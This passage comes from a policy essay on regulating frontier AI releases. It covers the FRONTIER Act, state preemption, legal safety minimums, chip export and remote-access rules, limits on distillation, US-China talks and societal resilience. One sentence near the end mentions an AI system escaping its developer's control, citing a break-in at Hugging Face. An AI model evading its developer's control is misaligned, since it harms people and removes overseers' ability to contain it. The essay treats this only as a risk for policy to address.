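| Anthropic's October draft | Unlicensed evaluators assess the model | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |

None of these was law in early December 2026. The existing federal arrangement is voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies may offer their models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

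A proposal published that November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), addresses the missing standard. Government scientists and security agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much like the Department of Energy's levels for nuclear facilities. Examiners would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. A common scale would stop D from choosing its own level, if the agencies could measure a model's danger well enough to assign it one.

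### Bad tests and the burden of proof

Amodei gives the best argument against having passed such laws earlier. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose what they were doing, so that later rules could be based on better evidence. Amodei now thinks the evidence is good enough to write those rules.

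This is convincing for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model break into a simulated network, but less so for biology, where Anthropic's tests were still inconclusive in early 2026. A law can let a regulator choose the tests so that they can be updated. The FRONTIER Act does this quite well because an outside assessor would have to explain how it will keep its methods current, and would lose its licence if they became obsolete.

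Even with better procedures, the decision on an ambiguous result depends on who has the burden of proof. An unclear result stops the release if the developer has to show that its model is safe, but not if the government has to show that the model is dangerous. Two laws with the same written standard could therefore produce very different effective thresholds. At an emergency hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the burden would be on the government. Amodei compares AI with aircraft and medicines, for which the burden is largely on the manufacturer.

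### Who bears the cost

Rules cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. An expensive test required by law could therefore strengthen the "cartel" of leading companies that Aidan Gomez of Cohere complained of. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small developers, but a small developer with a comparable system can set the effective threshold as easily as a large one. A better answer is to base the duty on what a model can do and use public money to pay for small companies' tests. Large companies would still have more lawyers, but the cost of testing wouldn't keep small companies out.

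Researchers who depend on open models have more at stake, because a rule against dangerous open weights would remove models that they couldn't replace with a hosted service. Mowshowitz reports that critics attacked the FRONTIER Act because a regulator could threaten open models by moving the Act's thresholds. The thresholds can only go up, so the critics have less reason to worry than they suggest. Sharing a model with others mainly to develop or evaluate it also doesn't count as deployment under the bill. Publishing the weights of an existing model could require a fresh risk assessment, which seems reasonable given how much publication changes.

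Mowshowitz replies more broadly that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. He is right, but that doesn't settle which models a law should restrict. If an open model adds nothing to what people can already do, blocking it hinders researchers and makes nobody safer. A legal minimum for open weights is therefore easiest to defend when it covers only a few measured abilities and gives developers a published way to show that their model lacks them.

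### Overriding the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law the bill would block. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, but the bill's override has no end date. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office argues that a single national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

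Differing state laws are inconvenient for companies, but they can raise the effective threshold. A developer that sells one model across the country has to satisfy the strictest state's law unless it leaves that state or builds a separate version. The strictest law then sets the threshold for the whole country, rather than the least cautious developer, as happens when developers choose for themselves. A national standard that replaces the strictest state law with a weaker one would lower the threshold.

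It is debatable whether this bill would do so. Its 72-hour deadline for incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, and it adds emergency orders that no state has. But some companies with revenue above $500 million would escape the heavier duties because they hadn't spent $1 billion on AI. States might also keep the important power to ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Such a ban, like the one New York dropped, doesn't require disclosure, audits or incident reports, so it arguably falls outside the override.

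On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to set binding federal standards, with compulsory independent audits, and to leave states free to go further. That would keep the advantage of a national minimum. Companies would dislike it because they would gain federal duties without relief from state ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that industry, civil society and labour groups had all objected to the June draft.

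### When the minimum becomes the norm

A careful company may treat a legal minimum as permission to do less. It can tell customers and courts that it met the standard, and spending more than the law requires is harder to justify to investors. In Polborn's model, competing developers all end up at the same level of safety anyway, so a legal minimum would probably become that level.

If a harm can come from any single release, the public loses no protection when stricter developers relax to the legal limit. Suppose a law caps the risk of a release at 1 percent. Developers A and B, which used to tolerate 0.1 and 0.5 percent, relax to 1 percent, and D has to drop from 5 percent to 1. The effective threshold therefore also falls from 5 percent to 1. A's and B's stricter limits had never kept a system with a 1 percent risk from the public, because D would have released it.

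When harm grows with each company's own customer base, a legal minimum reduces total harm only if it is strict enough to outweigh the harm added by careful companies relaxing to it. In the earlier example of misleading medical advice, the four developers misled 10,300 of their 40 million users, and most of those misled were D's users. If a law allowed one in 10,000 and all four companies settled there, the total would fall to 4,000. If it allowed one in 2,000, the total would rise to 20,000. The break-even point is about one in 3,900.

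Lawmakers can reduce this danger by raising the minimum as safety methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would have the government review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year. Lawmakers can also keep companies liable for harm even when they have met the standard, so that they still have a reason to take extra care. A minimum that requires only D to change its behaviour is more likely to pass, because A, B and C have no reason to oppose it, but it also lets them reduce their own precautions the most and still comply.

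## 2022 to 2026: developers the law does not reach

A legal minimum binds only the developers a government can punish. If American law stopped developers A, B and C from releasing a dangerous system, a company in Beijing or an American start-up too small for the law to cover could still release a comparable one. Congress could cover the start-up by changing the thresholds that exempt it. A foreign company that publishes a model's weights and sells nothing in the United States is much harder to punish, because it has no American revenue.

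US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a sweeping conclusion from this on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

Bessent was talking about development, and a minimum standard for releases requires less. A company that spends a month having outsiders test a finished model can keep building the next one, so its country's lead in what it can build doesn't shrink. Even a pause in development would leave the country ahead if it were shorter than the lead. Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks, so a one-month pause would have left American companies three to six months ahead. In May, Bessent called keeping the US lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026,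 *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

A pause might also shorten the lead by less than the length of the pause, because a follower that learns partly by copying the leader's models has less to copy when the leader stops. But several pauses could use up the whole lead, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how long that lead is. Bessent's objection is therefore strong against a pause of a year or more but weak against a few weeks of testing.

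### Closing one route at a time

Governments and companies can lengthen the lead by making it harder for others to catch up. In Commey's model, an attacker can get a substitute by independent routes, each with its own yearly rate. These rates add up, so it is easy to estimate how much closing one route helps.

Suppose an attacker's rate of obtaining a model is 1.2 per year from rivals' open releases, 0.5 from copying a model through its outputs and 0.3 from theft. The total is 2 per year, so the average wait is six months. Ending all copying would cut the total to 1.5 and lengthen the wait to eight months. Halving the rate of open releases as well would lengthen it to just over 13 months. The routes aren't independent, since rivals use copying to build the models they release, so ending copying could lengthen the wait further. But the attacker will eventually obtain a model as long as one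 route stays open.

### Chip controls

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022 and updated the restrictions broadly a year later, according to the National Law Review. Since November 2023, Chinese companies have also needed licences for chips used by their subsidiaries abroad. The US government confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

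The government has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the government also relaxed its policy on exporting some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government would now consider each application under strict conditions, where before it had presumed that it would refuse a licence.

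Chinese developers could still get computing power by renting chips in another country's data centre and using them over the internet, so that no chip entered China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts most American companies operating in those countries.

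"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chips' computing power, at one data centre or a linked group of them. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match today's 10²⁶ models in a little over three years, so a fixed limit on chips would delay a dangerous ability but not rule it out.

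Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. This is a worst-case forecast, since some data centres may get licences.

A longer gap between releases matters because users get a new ability only when the follower next releases a model. Suppose each of Moonshot's models is three months behind the leaders when it comes out. With a release every six months, an ability that first appears at a leading company reaches Moonshot's users three to nine months later, or six months on average. With a release every year, the wait is three to fifteen months, or nine on average. If Z.ai also released one model a year, three months behind the leaders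 and halfway between Moonshot's releases, the average wait for an open model would again be six months.

Chip controls also apply regardless of how careful a developer is. They slow a Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly as much as one that doesn't, and they don't restrict a careless American one. Even if every Chinese developer stopped, American open models such as Amazon's Ergo could still follow about six months behind the best closed ones. In principle, the US government could give Chinese companies a reason to be careful by offering licences to those that accept a common standard for releases.

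The Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). Bessent's department therefore helped write a measure that could lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead leaves more room for the delays he ruled out.

### Limits on copying

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, can save a developer a lot of time and money. The company being copied can limit how many questions each customer asks, close accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, and hide the reasoning its model writes before answering.

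These defences seem to be working to some extent. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next major model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one of The Business Times' sources said. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The two causes are hard to separate. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun blames the chip controls for delays across the Chinese industry. Tencent has also postponed its next model.

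Z.ai still released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Limits on distillation can push a company to find other ways to improve its models. They also can't stop a developer from discovering the same methods itself, and they inconvenience honest customers who need to ask a lot of questions.

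Outsiders can't distil a model that a company keeps entirely private. Defences against distillation matter most once the company starts selling access, because a copy can then give the model's capabilities to people the company would turn away. A developer that can prevent copying can therefore release a hosted model with less fear of strengthening a rival.

### Where people may use a model

Governments can also restrict who uses a foreign model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record, a news site, covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The House report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called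 the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Such a ban could do some good. A hidden flaw in a model harms the organisations that rely on it, so keeping the model out of power stations protects them from that flaw. A rule that cut a careless model's users from ten million to one million would prevent about nine tenths of the harm from errors such as bad medical advice, provided the replacement was safe.

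A procurement rule applies only to federal contractors, so it doesn't stop criminals from using a model. Ordering websites to stop hosting the model's weights would make them harder to find, which might deter a casual user, but people could still share copies directly, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. Both measures would leave the model available to a determined attacker, so they don't change the effective threshold for a harm that one such attacker could cause.

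The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. That would reduce dependence on Chinese companies, but it could let more developers release dangerous models. The recommendation is safer if the American models have to meet a minimum standard before anyone publishes their weights.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between governments could cover developers that each country's own law does not. The United States and China already have a shared interest in such an agreement, because a model that helps criminals attack American hospitals will also help them attack Chinese ones. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the delegations planned a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from what Lawder called "non-state bad actors". The protocol would address a problem close to the one that open weights create.

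The steps that followed were more modest. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) in The Korea Times. On 10 November Bessent described a wider dialogue in which the two sides would also share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

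The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). None of these announcements included a limit on what either country's companies may publish.

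China could impose such a limit alone, but the rules that Özcan and colleagues described in July 2025 did not. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. They deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for abilities a developer didn't expect. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures give Beijing experience of checking AI services before launch, but a developer can satisfy rules about political content and still publish a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

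A treaty on development would need inspectors or some other way to detect secret training runs, such as tracking chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium, a physical ingredient that governments can count, and suggest building location checks into the chips. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records could help two rivals check on each other. However, a location check doesn't show what a chip's owner is training.

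An agreement limited to open weights would be easier to verify than a broader one. The United States and China could agree on a few dangerous abilities, such as writing attacks on unpatched software, and require outside testing for them before a developer publishes a model's weights. Each government would still have to trust the other's testers. Because they would discover a breach only after the weights were public, the agreement would have to rely on the threat of a penalty to prevent one.

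Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading powers. Such threats would do little to restrain developer D, even if they deter a bid for dominance. No government is likely to risk a war to stop a company six months behind the leaders from publishing a hacking model.

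### Weights already downloaded

All of these measures affect future models or how people use existing ones. A chip rule can delay Moonshot's next release, but it can't remove Kimi K3 from the computers of people who downloaded it in July 2026. An agreement between Trump and Xi couldn't either, since neither government knows who has copies.

Chip controls can limit how many copies of a large model someone runs. Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, which puts it out of reach for most individuals. But the November limit on remote access is around 760 H100s and applies to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It wasn't designed to stop a criminal gang elsewhere from renting 64 chips for a weekend.

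The United States briefly had a rule on exporting model weights themselves, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered only unpublished weights, the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. Restoring it could help prevent deliberate transfers of private models, but export licences cannot control access to weights that anyone can already download.

### Preparing during the lag

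Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that if a capability will spread anyway, the remaining option is to be ready when it does. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so more people can afford to build it, and stopping all of them would take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner would rather prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability.

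If the cost of building a given AI system fell by two thirds each year, a system that cost $100 million would cost about $3.7 million three years later. A government that began by watching five companies might then have to watch hundreds.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Kapoor and Bommasani had earlier led the work on the marginal risk of open models. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capability. They want to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

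Unlike every measure above, resilience doesn't depend on the least cautious developer's cooperation. A hospital that installs updates automatically and keeps its backups offline is safer from an attacker using any model, whether it came from D, a thief or an unknown company. Resilience also places no burden on legitimate users of open models.

Slow-moving organisations are a problem for this plan, however. If people are slow to adopt new technology, attackers will be slower too, which makes the buffer longer. But a small criminal group can probably change its methods faster than a hospital can replace its software. This is why Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on institutional reform makes sense, and why resilience can't be the only defence in the next few months.

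Preparation works best against dangers that have a known repair. Software flaws are the clearest case, although open-source repairs lagged far behind discoveries even with the head start from Mythos. If defenders need ten months to protect themselves from a new ability and open models reproduce it after six, defenders are exposed for four months. If chip controls meant that open models took nine months instead, the exposure would fall to one month, and it would disappear if defenders also became a month faster. Delay and preparation therefore work better together than either does alone.

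Biological threats allow less time. A government could fairly quickly require companies that make DNA to order to check their orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Hendrycks and colleagues also cite. But developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and improving the air in public buildings can take years. A six-month buffer is too short for that work unless it starts before the ability appears. Regularly measuring what models can do is therefore valuable even when the results are still reassuring.

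Victims can do little to prepare for some harms. A person can't stop their face from being used in a fake sexual image, so the police and the courts mostly have to respond after somebody has made one. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the harm may begin before any release, as it did with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Outsiders also lose part of the buffer if a company discovers a dangerous ability in a private model and tells nobody. Laws requiring reports on internal models could help, as could early warnings to the organisations most at risk. The buffer exists only if the first developer to reach an ability holds it back. If D reaches it first and publishes the weights, everyone else gets the ability on the same day.
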